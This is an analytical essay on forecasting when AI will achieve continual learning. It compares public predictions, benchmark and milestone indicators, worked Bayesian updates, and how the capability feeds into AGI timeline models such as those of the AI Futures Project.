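Several well-known people have made public forecasts about continual learning. Dario Amodei and the researcher Sholto Douglas, both at Anthropic, were optimistic, which led some online commentators to wonder whether the company knew something that other researchers didn't, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* (2026). Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, was more cautious.

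| Forecaster | Forecast | When it is due | Obstacle to a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karpathy, October 2025 | About a decade to fix the shortcomings of agents, including continual learning | Around 2035 | Covers a whole list of problems |
| Douglas, December 2025 | Continual learning probably "solved in a satisfying way" in 2026 | End of 2026 | No test for "satisfying" |
| Mowshowitz, February 2026 | Solved mainly through skills and context, and clearly so "within the year" | End of 2026 or February 2027 | Clear to whom? |
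| Amodei, February 2026 | "Good chance" that Anthropic solves it in "the next year or two" | February 2027 to February 2028 | No number and no test |
| Amodei, February 2026 | About 50% that AI matches a video editor with six months in the job within one to three years | February 2027 to February 2029 | A range of deadlines, and one person's taste |

(Dwarkesh Patel's median of 2032 and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's even chance by the end of 2028 are for AI that learns on the job as well as a person does.)

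Only Douglas's forecast is definitely due by the end of 2026. He made it for a No Priors podcast episode that collected predictions for the coming year from people in the industry. Whether it comes true depends on what "solved" means. Under Patel's definition in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, a model's weights must update as it is used, and there is little published evidence that leading models can learn this way and keep what they learn. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, has an even stricter standard. He told Transformer that a system with human-level learning would have to gather its own training data from new experiences, work out what problem it was trying to solve, and learn new information without overwriting the old.

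Douglas's forecast looks better under a looser definition, since every system on *Continual Learning Bench* improved with experience. But even the best system achieved only about a quarter of the possible improvement, which hardly counts as solving the problem. Douglas never said what would count as solving it, so nobody can properly score his forecast.

Mowshowitz's forecast was right that leading systems get the gains measured so far from notes and context. Whether this is "plenty good enough" is still disputed. Patel, in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, was still rejecting the notes route in August 2026. Mowshowitz predicted that the answer would be clear, so disagreement among informed people at the deadline counts against his forecast. He may have meant twelve months, however, in which case the deadline is February 2027.

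Mowshowitz made a more testable claim in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*. Suppose someone spent six months teaching Claude Opus 4.6 their taste in video editing, with as much attention as they would give a new employee. He bet that the model, with Claude Code and a large collection of notes, could then do most of the job's tasks, though he expected it to still need human supervision, at least for now. A podcaster could run this experiment, and the result would be better evidence about the notes route than further argument.

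Amodei made his forecasts in an interview with Patel in February 2026. He described continual learning as "a single model learning on the job", but the only method he named was a longer input. So he might count a system as a success even if Patel's definition rules it out. Amodei had been vaguer in the summer of 2025, when he said that the problem seemed less difficult than people thought. He gave no date for solving it, so that remark can't be checked against a deadline.

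The video editor question is the best defined of the five. Patel asked when he would have no preference between a human editor who had worked for him for six months and an AI that had done the same. Amodei thought AI would reach this point once it amounted to a "country of geniuses in a data center", his phrase for AI that matches or exceeds Nobel laureates in intellect. His hunch, which he put at about 50/50, was that this was one to two years away, or perhaps one to three, and he was 95% to 99% sure it would happen within ten. These estimates are roughly consistent. If the chance is the same every year, an even chance within two years implies a 97% chance within ten, and an even chance within three years implies 90%.

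Karpathy's estimate of a decade covers all the work needed to turn today's agents into capable colleagues, including getting better at using computers and at handling images and sound. Continual learning could arrive years before the rest without contradicting him. He has also said that the field is "three or four or five" major papers away from continual learning, but we can't infer from this how long those papers will take.

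People close to the research know more than outsiders, but they also have more to gain from sounding optimistic. Ali Behrouz, lead author on Google's Nested Learning paper, had good reason to promote his method. But when an investor asked how far it went towards continual learning, he said he doubted it was enough, though it might be. Mowshowitz thinks Amodei's bold forecasts are honest too. He reasons that if everyone else expects something to take five years and you expect six months, you can predict two years and still look clever, so there is little to gain from saying six months. Mowshowitz underestimates how much an exciting forecast can help a company that is raising money.

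Spending can also show how confident someone is. Patel asked Amodei why, if he expected a "country of geniuses" so soon, Anthropic wasn't buying as much computing power as it could. Amodei replied that he was much surer about the technology than about when customers would pay for it, and that misjudging revenue growth by one year could bankrupt the company. Mowshowitz still thought Amodei sounded more confident in the interview than his business decisions suggested. Because revenue and technology are separate risks, Anthropic's spending gives only a rough idea of what Amodei believes about either.

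### How earlier forecasts turned out

Two of Amodei's older forecasts can now be checked, and people who followed both closely disagree about whether they were right. In 2023 he expected that within three years, someone could talk to an AI for an hour and find it hard to distinguish the AI from a generally well-educated person. Patel thinks Amodei was right, but had assumed that such a system would also automate much of white-collar work. Mowshowitz thinks the two are still very easy to tell apart, but that the forecast was right in spirit.

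Amodei also predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. He told Patel that this had come true at Anthropic, and that people had read too much into it. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, Mowshowitz calls the prediction "clearly wrong" for the world as a whole, though closer to the truth than the forecasts of people who expected little from AI coding. Much of the disagreement arises because Amodei didn't say whose code he meant.

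Surveys and tournaments have clearer criteria, and their recent errors on benchmarks have mostly been underestimates of progress. The researchers surveyed in 2016 were about five years too cautious about Atari games. They also didn't expect AI to write good high-school essays until 2026, but language models were doing so by early 2023. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and subject experts gave it 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute concluded that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert on its panel is substantially underestimating progress.

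Moving every expert's date for continual learning earlier to correct for this could be a mistake, because benchmarks are tasks that somebody has already made measurable, and developers can train their models to do well on them. Progress on other problems has sometimes been slower than expected. In 2021 the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of several benchmark scores for the following summer. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the forecasters predicted about 13%, and the best model scored 50%. On a test of an image classifier's resistance to deliberately misleading changes to its input, they predicted about 70%, and the best result was 67%. Continual learning may be more like competition mathematics, where a large model with the right training made rapid progress, or more like resistance to misleading images, where researchers still have no general solution.

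Experts also disagree a lot about specific achievements. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which a quarter of the experts gave an 81% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of open problems in mathematics, by 2040. Another quarter gave 30%. At least one of those groups must be badly calibrated on this kind of question, but we couldn't tell which from a single outcome.

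### Does skill carry over to questions without a trend?

Sarma and colleagues point out that good calibration on short-term questions doesn't guarantee accuracy about unprecedented events, and that nobody has a track record on AGI. They also cite the disagreement between superforecasters and experts in the 2022 tournament as a reason for doubt. That disagreement doesn't prove much by itself, since one of the two groups may turn out to have been right.

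Another problem with choosing forecasters by their scores on trend questions is that people can score well without understanding why models improve. When a benchmark has risen by ten points a year, anyone who extends the trend line will do fairly well. Extrapolation doesn't help with questions about continual learning, which has no progress curve. If the seed questions in Cooke's method all came from benchmarks with steady trends, the method might give most of the weight to the people who were best at extrapolation.

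Some of a practised forecaster's general habits probably carry over, such as reading the resolution criteria carefully, starting from a base rate, avoiding extreme probabilities without strong evidence and updating when something changes. They help prevent bad mistakes, such as treating a score of zero as proof that a capability is decades away. Knowledge of the research should count for more in judging whether a method for updating weights will work in a model a hundred times larger, because these habits don't help with that question.

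Comparing Steinhardt's MATH question with the image test gives slight evidence that people forecast better when they have a trend to follow, though two questions can't establish a pattern. The best MATH score at the time of the forecast was only about 7%, close to the floor, where a curve gives little guidance, and the forecasters missed by 37 points. They missed by about three points on the image test, where models were already well above the floor.

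Waiting to see whether continual learning arrives won't settle whose judgement to trust. Amodei gives it an even chance within three years. Someone who expects it to take about ten years, and thinks the chance is the same every year, should give it about 19% within three. Its arrival in that time would favour Amodei's forecast by about 2.7 to 1, while its failure to arrive would favour the other forecast by only 1.6 to 1. It would take seven separate failures of that kind to move the odds past 20 to 1.

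Organisers could get those results much sooner by asking about many capabilities at once. They could take every benchmark on which the best system scores near zero, ask forecasters for the chance that some system will pass 20% within a year, and score the answers. ARC-AGI-3 would have made a good question in March 2026, and Claude Opus 5's result would have settled it by July. The list would have to include benchmarks that seemed hopeless as well as promising ones, because leaving them out would bias the results in the same way that selective memory biases base rates. After about fifty questions, the scores would begin to show whether any forecasters can predict the end of a stall better than the base rate does. Their estimates for continual learning would then deserve extra weight.

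## Milestones and early indicators

In a milestone forecast, the forecaster watches for events that should come first if continual learning is on the way, instead of waiting years to see whether it arrives. The forecaster defines observable events and sets a deadline for each, judges how strongly each would count as evidence about continual learning, and updates the estimate when an event happens or its deadline passes.

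People seem to find nearer steps easier to forecast than distant ones. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) reports a survey that asked experts about five levels of AI, some fairly narrow and others close to AGI. Their forecasts for the lower levels of narrow AI had the earliest dates and the least uncertainty.

### Working out the update

Suppose a forecaster gives continual learning a 30% chance of arriving within three years. She picks an indicator and estimates that it has a 60% chance of appearing within the next year if continual learning will arrive within those three years, and a 20% chance if it won't.

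A forecaster can picture 1,000 possible futures. Continual learning arrives in 300 of them, and the indicator appears in 180 of those. The indicator also appears in 140 of the 700 futures where continual learning doesn't arrive. If she sees the indicator, she is in one of 320 futures, and continual learning arrives in 180 of them, so her estimate rises from 30% to 56%. If the year ends without the indicator, she is in one of the other 680. Continual learning arrives in 120 of those, so her estimate falls to about 18%.

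The same calculation is quicker with odds. A 30% chance means odds of 3 to 7. The indicator is three times as likely to appear if continual learning is coming than if it isn't, so seeing it multiplies the odds by three, to 9 to 7. Its absence is half as likely if continual learning is coming (0.4 against 0.8), so not seeing it halves the original odds, to 3 to 14.

A forecaster who starts the year at 30% has a 32% chance of seeing the indicator and rising to 56%, and a 68% chance of not seeing it and falling to 18%. Weighted by their probabilities, the two outcomes average about 30%, her starting estimate. Anyone who would raise their estimate if an indicator appeared, but leave it unchanged if it didn't, has made a mistake.

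The absence of an indicator is weaker evidence when its deadline is still far away. If the indicator is equally likely to appear in either half of the year, its absence in the first six months should lower the estimate only to 25%.

A second indicator with the same probabilities would raise the probability from 56% to 79%, but only if it is independent of the first once we know whether continual learning is coming. Two tests of memory for long conversations would probably be correlated, and if they always gave the same result, the second would add no information.

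### The AI Security Institute's indicators

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has compiled indicators for AI that could automate most cognitive work. In *Understanding AI Trajectories*, Heitmann, Hinrichsen and colleagues chose eight indicators through a literature review, expert interviews inside and outside AISI, and a workshop with AISI researchers. They describe the evidence as of September 2025, assess progress on each indicator and suggest what further evidence would help.

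AISI's *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems*, a summary published that October, groups the limitations under six headings.

| Limitation | Evidence that would suggest progress |
|---|---|
| Work that is hard to verify | Wins in competitions with human judges, such as essay prizes |
| Long tasks | Longer METR time horizons, and signs in a model's reasoning that it is trying to stay on task |
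| Messy surroundings | Success in field tests, such as running a vending machine at a profit |
| Reliability | Better scores on tests of hallucination and of long chains of reasoning |
| Adaptability | Better use of long histories, and models that adapt their own weights outside the laboratory |
| Original insight | More AI-generated hypotheses that turn out to be right, and AI-written papers in leading journals |

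Progress since then has been clearest on long tasks. In October 2025 AISI used METR's original doubling time of about seven months, which implied that models would complete month-long tasks by 2030. At the pace reported in autumn 2026, they would do so in 2027. AISI has also found that the length of the cybersecurity tasks models can complete on their own doubles every few months, and that recent models have exceeded its earlier trends.

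AI systems resolved two old mathematical conjectures in 2026, which is some evidence of original insight, although proofs are easier to check than most new ideas. METR failed to get useful new evaluations from models, which is a less encouraging sign for work that is hard to verify.

Continual learning comes under adaptability. Some of the experts thought AGI would be impossible without it, and AISI says current systems arguably have no natural way of doing it on their own. AISI suggests two ways developers could improve adaptability. One is to give models longer inputs or help them use their existing inputs better, which benchmarks such as LoCoMo and LongMemEval track. The other is to find fast, efficient ways to change a model's weights for a particular use. For this second approach, AISI suggests watching methods like SEAL, especially if they "move beyond lab demos and into real-world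 applications".

Pacchiardi and colleagues noted that memory features have spread, but that weight changes after deployment are still at the research stage. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, from the Oxford research group AIGI, explains that a company may instead train a new version on users' feedback, test it and then release it.

The spread of memory features should barely change a forecast, because companies had good commercial reasons to add them whether or not continual learning was close. If the chance of seeing them was 95% if it was close and 85% if it was not, seeing them raises a 30% estimate to 32%. A product that updates its own weights would be much stronger evidence, since it would be hard to build and sell without solving at least part of the problem.

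AISI's choice of experts may also have affected the list. AISI wanted to study near-term barriers, so it mostly interviewed people who think scaling up language models will be enough to produce AGI. People with that view are less likely to suggest signs of an entirely new learning method. AISI warns that the report does not represent the full range of expert opinion.

### Canaries

In *Canaries in Technology Mines* (2020), Cremer and Whittlestone proposed a method for finding early warnings in AI research. They called these warnings canaries, after the birds that miners took underground to warn them of bad air, and took the term from an article by the AI researcher Oren Etzioni. *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)* summarises Etzioni's three suggested canaries as AI that formulates its own learning problems, fully autonomous driving, and conversation systems that can answer complex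 queries.

Cremer and Whittlestone proposed a more systematic method than relying on one person's list. Organisers first ask experts which milestones lie on the way to some major event. The experts then map these milestones, drawing an arrow from one to another wherever progress on the first would make progress on the second more likely. A milestone with many outgoing arrows counts as a canary, because reaching it could speed up several other advances.

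One recommendation is to ask people only about what they know. A machine learning researcher can describe the limitations of methods she uses every day, and a psychologist can say which human abilities machines seem to lack, but neither is trained to identify the milestones on the way to human-level AI.

For a trial run, Cremer and Whittlestone interviewed 25 experts in fields from machine learning to animal cognition. They asked, among other things, what deep learning would never be able to do. The answers produced more than 30 milestones, including continual learning. Cremer and Whittlestone then mapped the milestones themselves, using a fuzzy cognitive map. In this type of diagram, each milestone can have a value between 0 and 1 for how fully it is present. Each arrow can also have a weight for the strength of the connection, but they left the weights out.

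One of the two canaries they found was flexible memory, the ability to store, recognise and reuse knowledge. An arrow leads from it to continual learning because a system that learns over time has to store old information, retrieve it and revise it when new information arrives. Other arrows lead to learning from changing data, reinterpreting old data, making analogies, and coping with environments where rewards come long after the actions that earned them. The other canary was the ability to form abstract, symbol-like representations, which they thought would help with grammar, mathematics and flexible memory.

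In *Artificial Canaries*, Cremer and Whittlestone (2021) added a third canary, the ability to reason about things that a scene doesn't directly show, such as someone's intentions. They also widened the definition of a canary to include bottlenecks, so a milestone with a single outgoing arrow can be a canary if it is the only way to reach something important.

Models' progress since 2020 shows how hard such a map is to use. By 2025 GPT-5 had full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing on the AGI test, but zero for long-term storage. This doesn't contradict the map, because an arrow only means that progress is more likely. But the trial run never specified a test for symbol-like representations, so researchers could argue for years about whether language models acquired them along the way, which makes this milestone useless as an early warning.

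The number of arrows also depends on how people divide the milestones. Cremer and Whittlestone kept each expert's own wording and admit that some entries may describe the same problem. If learning continually and learning from changing data are one ability, flexible memory loses one of its five arrows, while splitting an ability in two would add an arrow without any new knowledge about AI. Cremer and Whittlestone describe the results as preliminary and say that a wider group of experts should check the map.

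Such maps also go out of date. *Alternative Techniques for Mapping Paths to HLAI* (2019) reviews a 2009 workshop that mapped milestones towards human-level AI. It praises the workshop's systematic effort, but finds that the map never amounted to a roadmap and that a decade of progress had made it less relevant.

In their 2021 paper, Cremer and Whittlestone argue for a low threshold when choosing canaries, since they would rather monitor a few false ones than miss a real one. A low threshold makes sense for deciding what to watch, but a forecaster who uses one should expect more false alarms and update less on each. Cremer and Whittlestone also warn that a good map of milestones could help researchers reach them sooner.

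### The Exam's five tiers

*Continual Learning Exam* has a ladder designed specifically for continual learning. Its five tiers describe how much of the learning process an agent manages for itself, and each tier requires everything in the tiers below it. These tiers are separate from the five difficulty levels of the Exam's tasks.

| Tier | What the agent can do |
|---|---|
| T1 | Learn by fixed rules, which decide what it learns from, when it updates and how it stores and reuses knowledge |
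| T2 | Make those decisions itself within one family of tasks, and check and revise what it has learned |
| T3 | Adapt its way of learning to unfamiliar fields, without a new procedure from people, while keeping and transferring what it knew |
| T4 | Plan and carry out research on a problem that people set, check the findings and reuse them later |
| T5 | Choose its own research problems and change its priorities as findings accumulate |

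The Exam's developers place current agents such as Claude Cowork and Codex at T1, with early signs of T2. People design the memory and skill systems, but the agents have some choice about what to keep and reuse.

The step from T2 to T3 matters most for forecasting continual learning. T3 is roughly what an employee does when they get better at a job over six months, then move to another department and learn a new job without forgetting the old one. T4 and T5 go beyond what most jobs require.

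The tiers measure an agent's independence, but a forecaster may also care how much the agent improves and whether its weights change. An agent could make every decision about its own learning and still improve very little. It could also reach T3 with fixed weights and a good set of notes, because the Exam's definition of learning includes changes to the weights, to the stored notes and skills, or to both.

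The Exam's pass rates don't show which tier an agent has reached. But its tasks cover 12 professional domains, so testers could use them to build a direct test of T3. They would have an agent work through tasks in 11 domains, then compare its results in the twelfth with those of a copy that had no experience of the other 11. They would then retest the agent on new tasks from the first domain to see what it had forgotten.

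### How a milestone can mislead

A system can reach a milestone by a shortcut. Sarma and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4 guessed a missing answer option in MMLU questions 57% of the time, which suggests that it may have seen the test in training. They also describe how Meta entered a specially tuned version of Llama 4 Maverick on a public leaderboard that was substantially different from the version it released.

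A developer can raise a model's score on a memory benchmark by giving it a longer input, whether or not the model learns anything from its experience. In the worked example, a shortcut like this would make the indicator more likely to appear even if continual learning wasn't coming. If that probability rose from 0.2 to 0.4, seeing the indicator would raise the estimate only to 39%. At 0.6, the indicator would carry no information. Forecasters can easily neglect this probability because they choose an indicator by imagining how the capability will arrive, and it takes a separate effort to imagine how the indicator could appear without it.

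Steps can also come in an unexpected order. An AI system that resolves an old conjecture does part of what T4 describes, but may keep nothing that would help it with the next problem. Among Etzioni's canaries, chatbots that answer complex questions have been in everyday use since about 2023, while driverless taxis operate in only some cities. Whether those taxis count as fully autonomous driving depends on how the term is defined, and people will choose definitions that give the answer they want.

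Forecasters can also change their minds about what a milestone means after it is reached. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports what interviewed researchers said would considerably change their views on the automation of AI research. They mentioned coding ability most often, and several cited METR's time horizons, with figures such as 30 minutes, one hour and 40 hours. One suggested looking for AI that makes researchers ten times as productive. GPT-6 Astra can now reportedly finish tasks that take a person about a working week, so anyone who was waiting for 40 hours should have updated by now. They could easily decide instead that 40 hours wasn't so important. Forecasters can make this harder by writing down, along with each milestone, the probability they would adopt if it were reached.

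Two of the researchers said they would look for companies keeping their best models for internal use. If companies do this, outsiders may miss a milestone that has already happened. If the public heard about only half of the cases in which the indicator appeared, the probabilities of seeing it would drop to 0.3 and 0.1. Seeing it would still raise the estimate to 56%, but not seeing it would lower the estimate only to 25%.

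### No fire alarm

Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* argued that many signs will precede AGI, but none will make people agree that it is close. The essay describes a 1968 psychology experiment in which students filled in questionnaires while smoke entered the room. Students who were alone usually reported the smoke, but in most groups of three nobody did, because each student saw the others staying calm. Yudkowsky argued that a fire alarm is useful mainly because everybody knows that everybody else has heard it, so nobody feels foolish for leaving.

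He also argued that even the people closest to a breakthrough may not see it coming. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was 50 years away, and they flew in 1903. Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he oversaw the first one.

Yudkowsky picked these cases because the experts were wrong, so they don't show how often breakthroughs arrive without warning. Both also came with some warning. By 1902 the Wrights had a much better glider that they could steer reliably, which gave anyone following their work good reason to predict powered flight sooner. Fermi's team built a series of test piles and measured how close each came to sustaining a reaction, but outsiders couldn't follow those measurements because the work was secret. Forecasters today could likewise be unable to see AI companies' internal results.

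The essay gives a good reason not to be reassured when no milestones have been reached. An indicator might have a 20% chance of appearing if continual learning is coming and a 5% chance if it isn't. Seeing it would raise a 30% estimate to 63%, but its absence would lower the estimate only to 27%, because a breakthrough could still come without any early signs.

There may also be too little time between the warning and the event. Cremer and Whittlestone say their method assumes some delay after a canary, and that progress could sometimes be too fast for there to be a delay. The best score on ARC-AGI-3 went from 0.5% to 62.7% in six months, so someone who checked once a year could have missed the whole rise.

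### Triggers for a reassessment

Agreeing in advance how to react to a milestone partly solves the problem of the smoke-filled room. Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments set explicit triggers, tied to observable events, that would require them to reconsider their plans. Their two examples are AI systems showing that they can complete multi-week software projects on their own, and AI systems substantially automating more than 50% of AI research. Either would mean revising the assumptions behind scenarios in which AGI takes a long time.

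People can set a trigger without an exact probability. It commits them to revisit a question they might otherwise put off, and everyone involved knows beforehand what will activate it.

The software example may be close. At the fastest reported pace, METR's time horizon would grow from one working week to two in less than four months. But planners might reasonably want a success rate above METR's 50% before saying AI can do a project on its own.

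The research example is harder to judge. It isn't obvious how to divide research into percentages, and only the companies can see how much of their own work AI does. Sarma's group wants the companies to develop standard ways of measuring this share, but says each may hesitate to share its results if its competitors don't share theirs.

They also recommend tracking several imperfect indicators in near real time and matching the response to the kind of evidence. For example, security measures should be based on what models can do, while policies for workers can wait until effects on jobs and productivity are visible.

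### Three milestones for continual learning

These milestones track progress toward an AI system that, by the end of 2029, improves at a job over six months about as much as a capable new employee does and keeps its earlier skills. Each milestone covers a different part of the problem and has a deadline at the end of 2027.

*Broad gains.* A system achieves an average normalised gain of at least 50% on *Continual Learning Bench* or a successor, with a gain clearly above zero in every domain. The best average in June 2026 was about 25%, with almost no learning in some domains. The system may keep its experience in notes or in its input, but the benchmark's developers must have written the tasks after the system's training ended, so that it cannot have trained on them.

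One milestone is a model that retains what it learns through weight updates. An independent tester gives the model 200 new documents one at a time, and the model updates its weights after each. The tester then removes all notes, tools and history. To pass, the model must correctly answer at least 80% of questions about the documents, do about as well on the first 50 documents as on the last 50, and lose no more than two points on a fixed set of older tests. SEAL's small model answered 43.8% correctly after training on 200 passages together, which is an easier task.

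*A product that learns.* A leading AI company sells a general-purpose assistant whose weights change at least weekly in response to one customer's use, and keeps it on sale for at least three months. The company must confirm in its technical documents that the weights change. A small set of extra weights trained for that customer would count, but a new version of a shared model trained on everyone's feedback would not.

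The probabilities in the next table are rough judgements, and the estimates start from the same 30% as before.

| Milestone | Chance if continual learning is coming | Chance if it isn't | Estimate if it happens | Estimate if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad gains | 0.70 | 0.35 | 46% | 17% |
| Lasting weight updates | 0.50 | 0.10 | 68% | 19% |
| A product that learns | 0.40 | 0.10 | 63% | 22% |

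Broad gains would raise the estimate least if they happened, because better use of notes could produce them without leading to a system that learns a job as people do. Lasting weight updates or a product that learns would each raise the estimate above 50%, so either would be a sensible reason to redo the whole forecast. If both happened, multiplying their effects would give 90%, which is too high because the two are partly the same evidence. A company that could sell such a product could probably also pass the test with 200 documents.

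## Putting a missing capability into a timeline for AGI

Henning's last premise is that if AGI requires continual learning, confident timelines for AGI have no foundation. A forecaster can test this by writing out how the uncertainty about one capability affects the whole forecast:

P(AGI by a date) = r × [(1 − q) + q × p]

Here r is the chance that everything else AGI needs is ready by the date, q is the chance that AGI requires continual learning, and p is the chance that continual learning has arrived by the date, given that the rest is ready. The bracket adds the chance that AGI doesn't need continual learning (1 − q) to the chance that AGI needs it and somebody has built it (q × p).

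Suppose r is 0.7. The table shows the chance of AGI for different values of q and p.

| Chance that AGI requires continual learning (q) | p = 0 | p = 0.2 | p = 0.9 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 56% | 59% | 69% | 70% |
| 0.6 | 28% | 36% | 66% | 70% |
| 1 | 0% | 14% | 63% | 70% |

With q at 0.6, raising p from 0.2 to 0.9 raises the chance of AGI from 36% to 66%. Even someone who knew nothing about p could put the chance between 28% and 70%. The width of that range is r × q, so it grows with q.

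Henning's premise is closest to true in the bottom row, where AGI certainly needs continual learning. If there were no evidence about p, the forecast there could be anything from 0% to 70%. But even then, the premise fails for forecasts that AGI will not arrive soon. If r is 0.05 for the end of next year, the chance of AGI by then is at most 5%, whatever happens with continual learning.

A forecaster who is uncertain about p can still give a single number. If she thinks p is equally likely to be anything from 0.2 to 0.9, she can use the average, 0.55, and get 51%.

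The value of q depends on what people mean by AGI. On the test by Hendrycks and colleagues, q is 1 by definition because the test includes long-term storage. If AGI means AI that can do most office work, q depends on whether notes and long inputs are good enough for that work.

Forecasters can easily overlook that p is conditional on the rest being ready. If "the rest" includes AI systems that are very good at AI research, those systems could help solve continual learning. A forecaster might give continual learning a 30% chance of being solved overall, but 60% if everything else is in place. With r at 0.7 and q at 0.6, setting p to 0.6 instead of 0.3 raises the chance of AGI from 41% to 53%. Much of the best-known argument about continual learning and timelines is about how big this adjustment should be.

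### Patel and Kokotajlo

In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel named the lack of on-the-job learning as a main reason large companies weren't using language models to transform their work. He estimated that if AI progress stopped that day, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would go away. His q for automating office work was therefore close to 1.

Patel gave even odds that by 2028 AI could do a small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing missing receipts. His date for AI that learns any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person was 2032. He saw no obvious way to add continual learning to existing models, but thought seven years was a long time, since GPT-1 had just come out seven years earlier. That comparison is a loose analogy with an unusually fast period, and he described his probabilities as "super wide".

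Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, replied that he agreed with most of this, including roughly the date for taxes. Their only serious disagreement was about continual learning, which he gave an even chance of arriving by the end of 2028. He expected AI to outperform the best human programmers by early 2028. Research on algorithms would then speed up, AI would take over the rest of AI research, and the pace would increase again. An advance that feels like it should come in 2032 would then arrive in late 2028.

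The formula shows how much this disagreement matters. If Patel's chance is the same every year, even odds by the end of 2032 imply about 28% by the end of 2028, compared with Kokotajlo's 50%. With r at 0.7 and q at 0.6, the chance of AGI by then is 40% on Patel's figure and 49% on Kokotajlo's. If q is 1, the results are 19% and 35%. (Patel expects the yearly chance of AGI to fall after 2030, when developers can no longer increase training compute so quickly. That would put more of his probability in the early years and narrow the gap.)

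Patel rejected Kokotajlo's kind of argument in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025). He found it "super implausible" that automated researchers without a child's ability to learn would find the algorithm behind AGI, which people had been looking for for most of a century. He also argued that AI companies were paying for practice environments that teach models to use a web browser or build a spreadsheet, which would be a waste of money if a human-like learner were close. This second argument is weaker, because a company can sell those skills now whatever it expects later. Patel predicted that some company would release a first version of continual learning in 2026, and that reaching human level might take another five to ten years.

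Someone, apparently Kokotajlo, argued in response to that essay that automated researchers only need to make ordinary research much faster, not learn as people do. If continual learning were five to 15 years away at the normal pace, they might achieve it in one to three, a fivefold speedup.

The same response includes a reason to lower q. Tens of thousands of copies of a model could collect data from their work, identify the skills they lacked, build practice tasks and retrain the model. They might need a thousand times as much data as a person and still learn a new job sooner. The method would fail for skills that nobody can practise a thousand times, such as winning a war.

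Ryan Greenblatt also lowers q, at least for the automation of AI research. In a comment on Patel's first essay, he estimated that a human lifetime of learning takes about 3 × 10^23 operations, while developers would soon train models with 10^27, over 3,000 times as many. If an AI could learn as efficiently as the best people, using as little computation, training it with 10^27 operations would almost immediately make it far more capable than any of them. He therefore expects AI to automate AI research before it matches the best people at learning on the job. If he is right, AI could meet some definitions of AGI before it reaches Patel's milestone.

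By November 2026, Patel had moved much closer to Kokotajlo's dates. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) says he expects superintelligence by 2030. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building better successors, which build better ones in turn. He still maintains that models are less productive because they lack basic learning abilities.

### Continual learning in AI 2027 and the AI Futures models

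*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail how superhuman AI might arrive. According to Kokotajlo's replies to Patel, continual learning arrives gradually in that scenario. The leading company starts training its model on new data every week and eventually every day, and more and more of that data comes from real work. This clumsy solution is in place by early 2027. Around the middle of the year, automated research produces a more elegant one that is closer to how people learn.

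Early 2027 is only weeks away, so the first part of this story will soon be testable, although a company could train its internal models every week without telling anyone.

The AI Futures Project's later forecasts come from a mathematical model introduced in its *AI Futures Model* (2025), which predicts when AI will reach a series of milestones. One is an automated coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Another is a superhuman AI researcher, so capable that the company would prefer AI alone to a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. A third is a top-expert-dominating AI, which is better than the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

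Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added a new way to forecast when the automated coder will arrive. They estimate uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, and assume that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. In August, Kokotajlo's central estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an automated coder at an uplift of 20. Growing from 1 to 19 takes uplift minus 1 about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of mid-2028. If the current uplift were only 1.04, which he treats as roughly a lower bound, it would take almost nine doublings, and the automated coder would arrive in 2030.

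Continual learning has no parameter of its own in this calculation or elsewhere in the August description of the model, so it can affect the forecast only indirectly. If engineers lose time because their AI assistants forget what they learned last week, today's uplift is lower and the forecast date for the automated coder is later. Brendan Halstead makes a similar point about the difficulty of getting AI to reason soundly and do what its developers intend. According to the AI Futures Project update, he thinks the uplift trend should already include this weakness, but that the trend might slow if other abilities improve much faster and this one becomes the bottleneck. The same could happen with continual learning, and forecasters could not predict it from a smooth curve of past uplift.

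Timelines can be very uncertain even when there is a progress curve. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reports that one of the original model's 33 parameters could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. The parameter describes whether each doubling of METR's time horizon gets easier than the last. Disagreement about the shape of a well-measured curve can therefore produce a 21-year range, which is one reason the group started using uplift and revenue as well. METR's simpler model, which has eight parameters, predicts that 99% of AI research will be automated in about 2032.

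AI Futures Project's published forecasts have moved both earlier and later. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's date for an automated coder more than a year earlier. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) made the biggest change, in November.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2027 the most likely single year, with medians somewhat later |
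| December 2025 | Full automation of coding | About three to five years later than in the previous model |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo's median moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | Halstead gives 60% by January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027, according to all the forecasters |
| November 2026 | Top-expert-dominating AI | 35% to 65% before 2028, depending on the forecaster |

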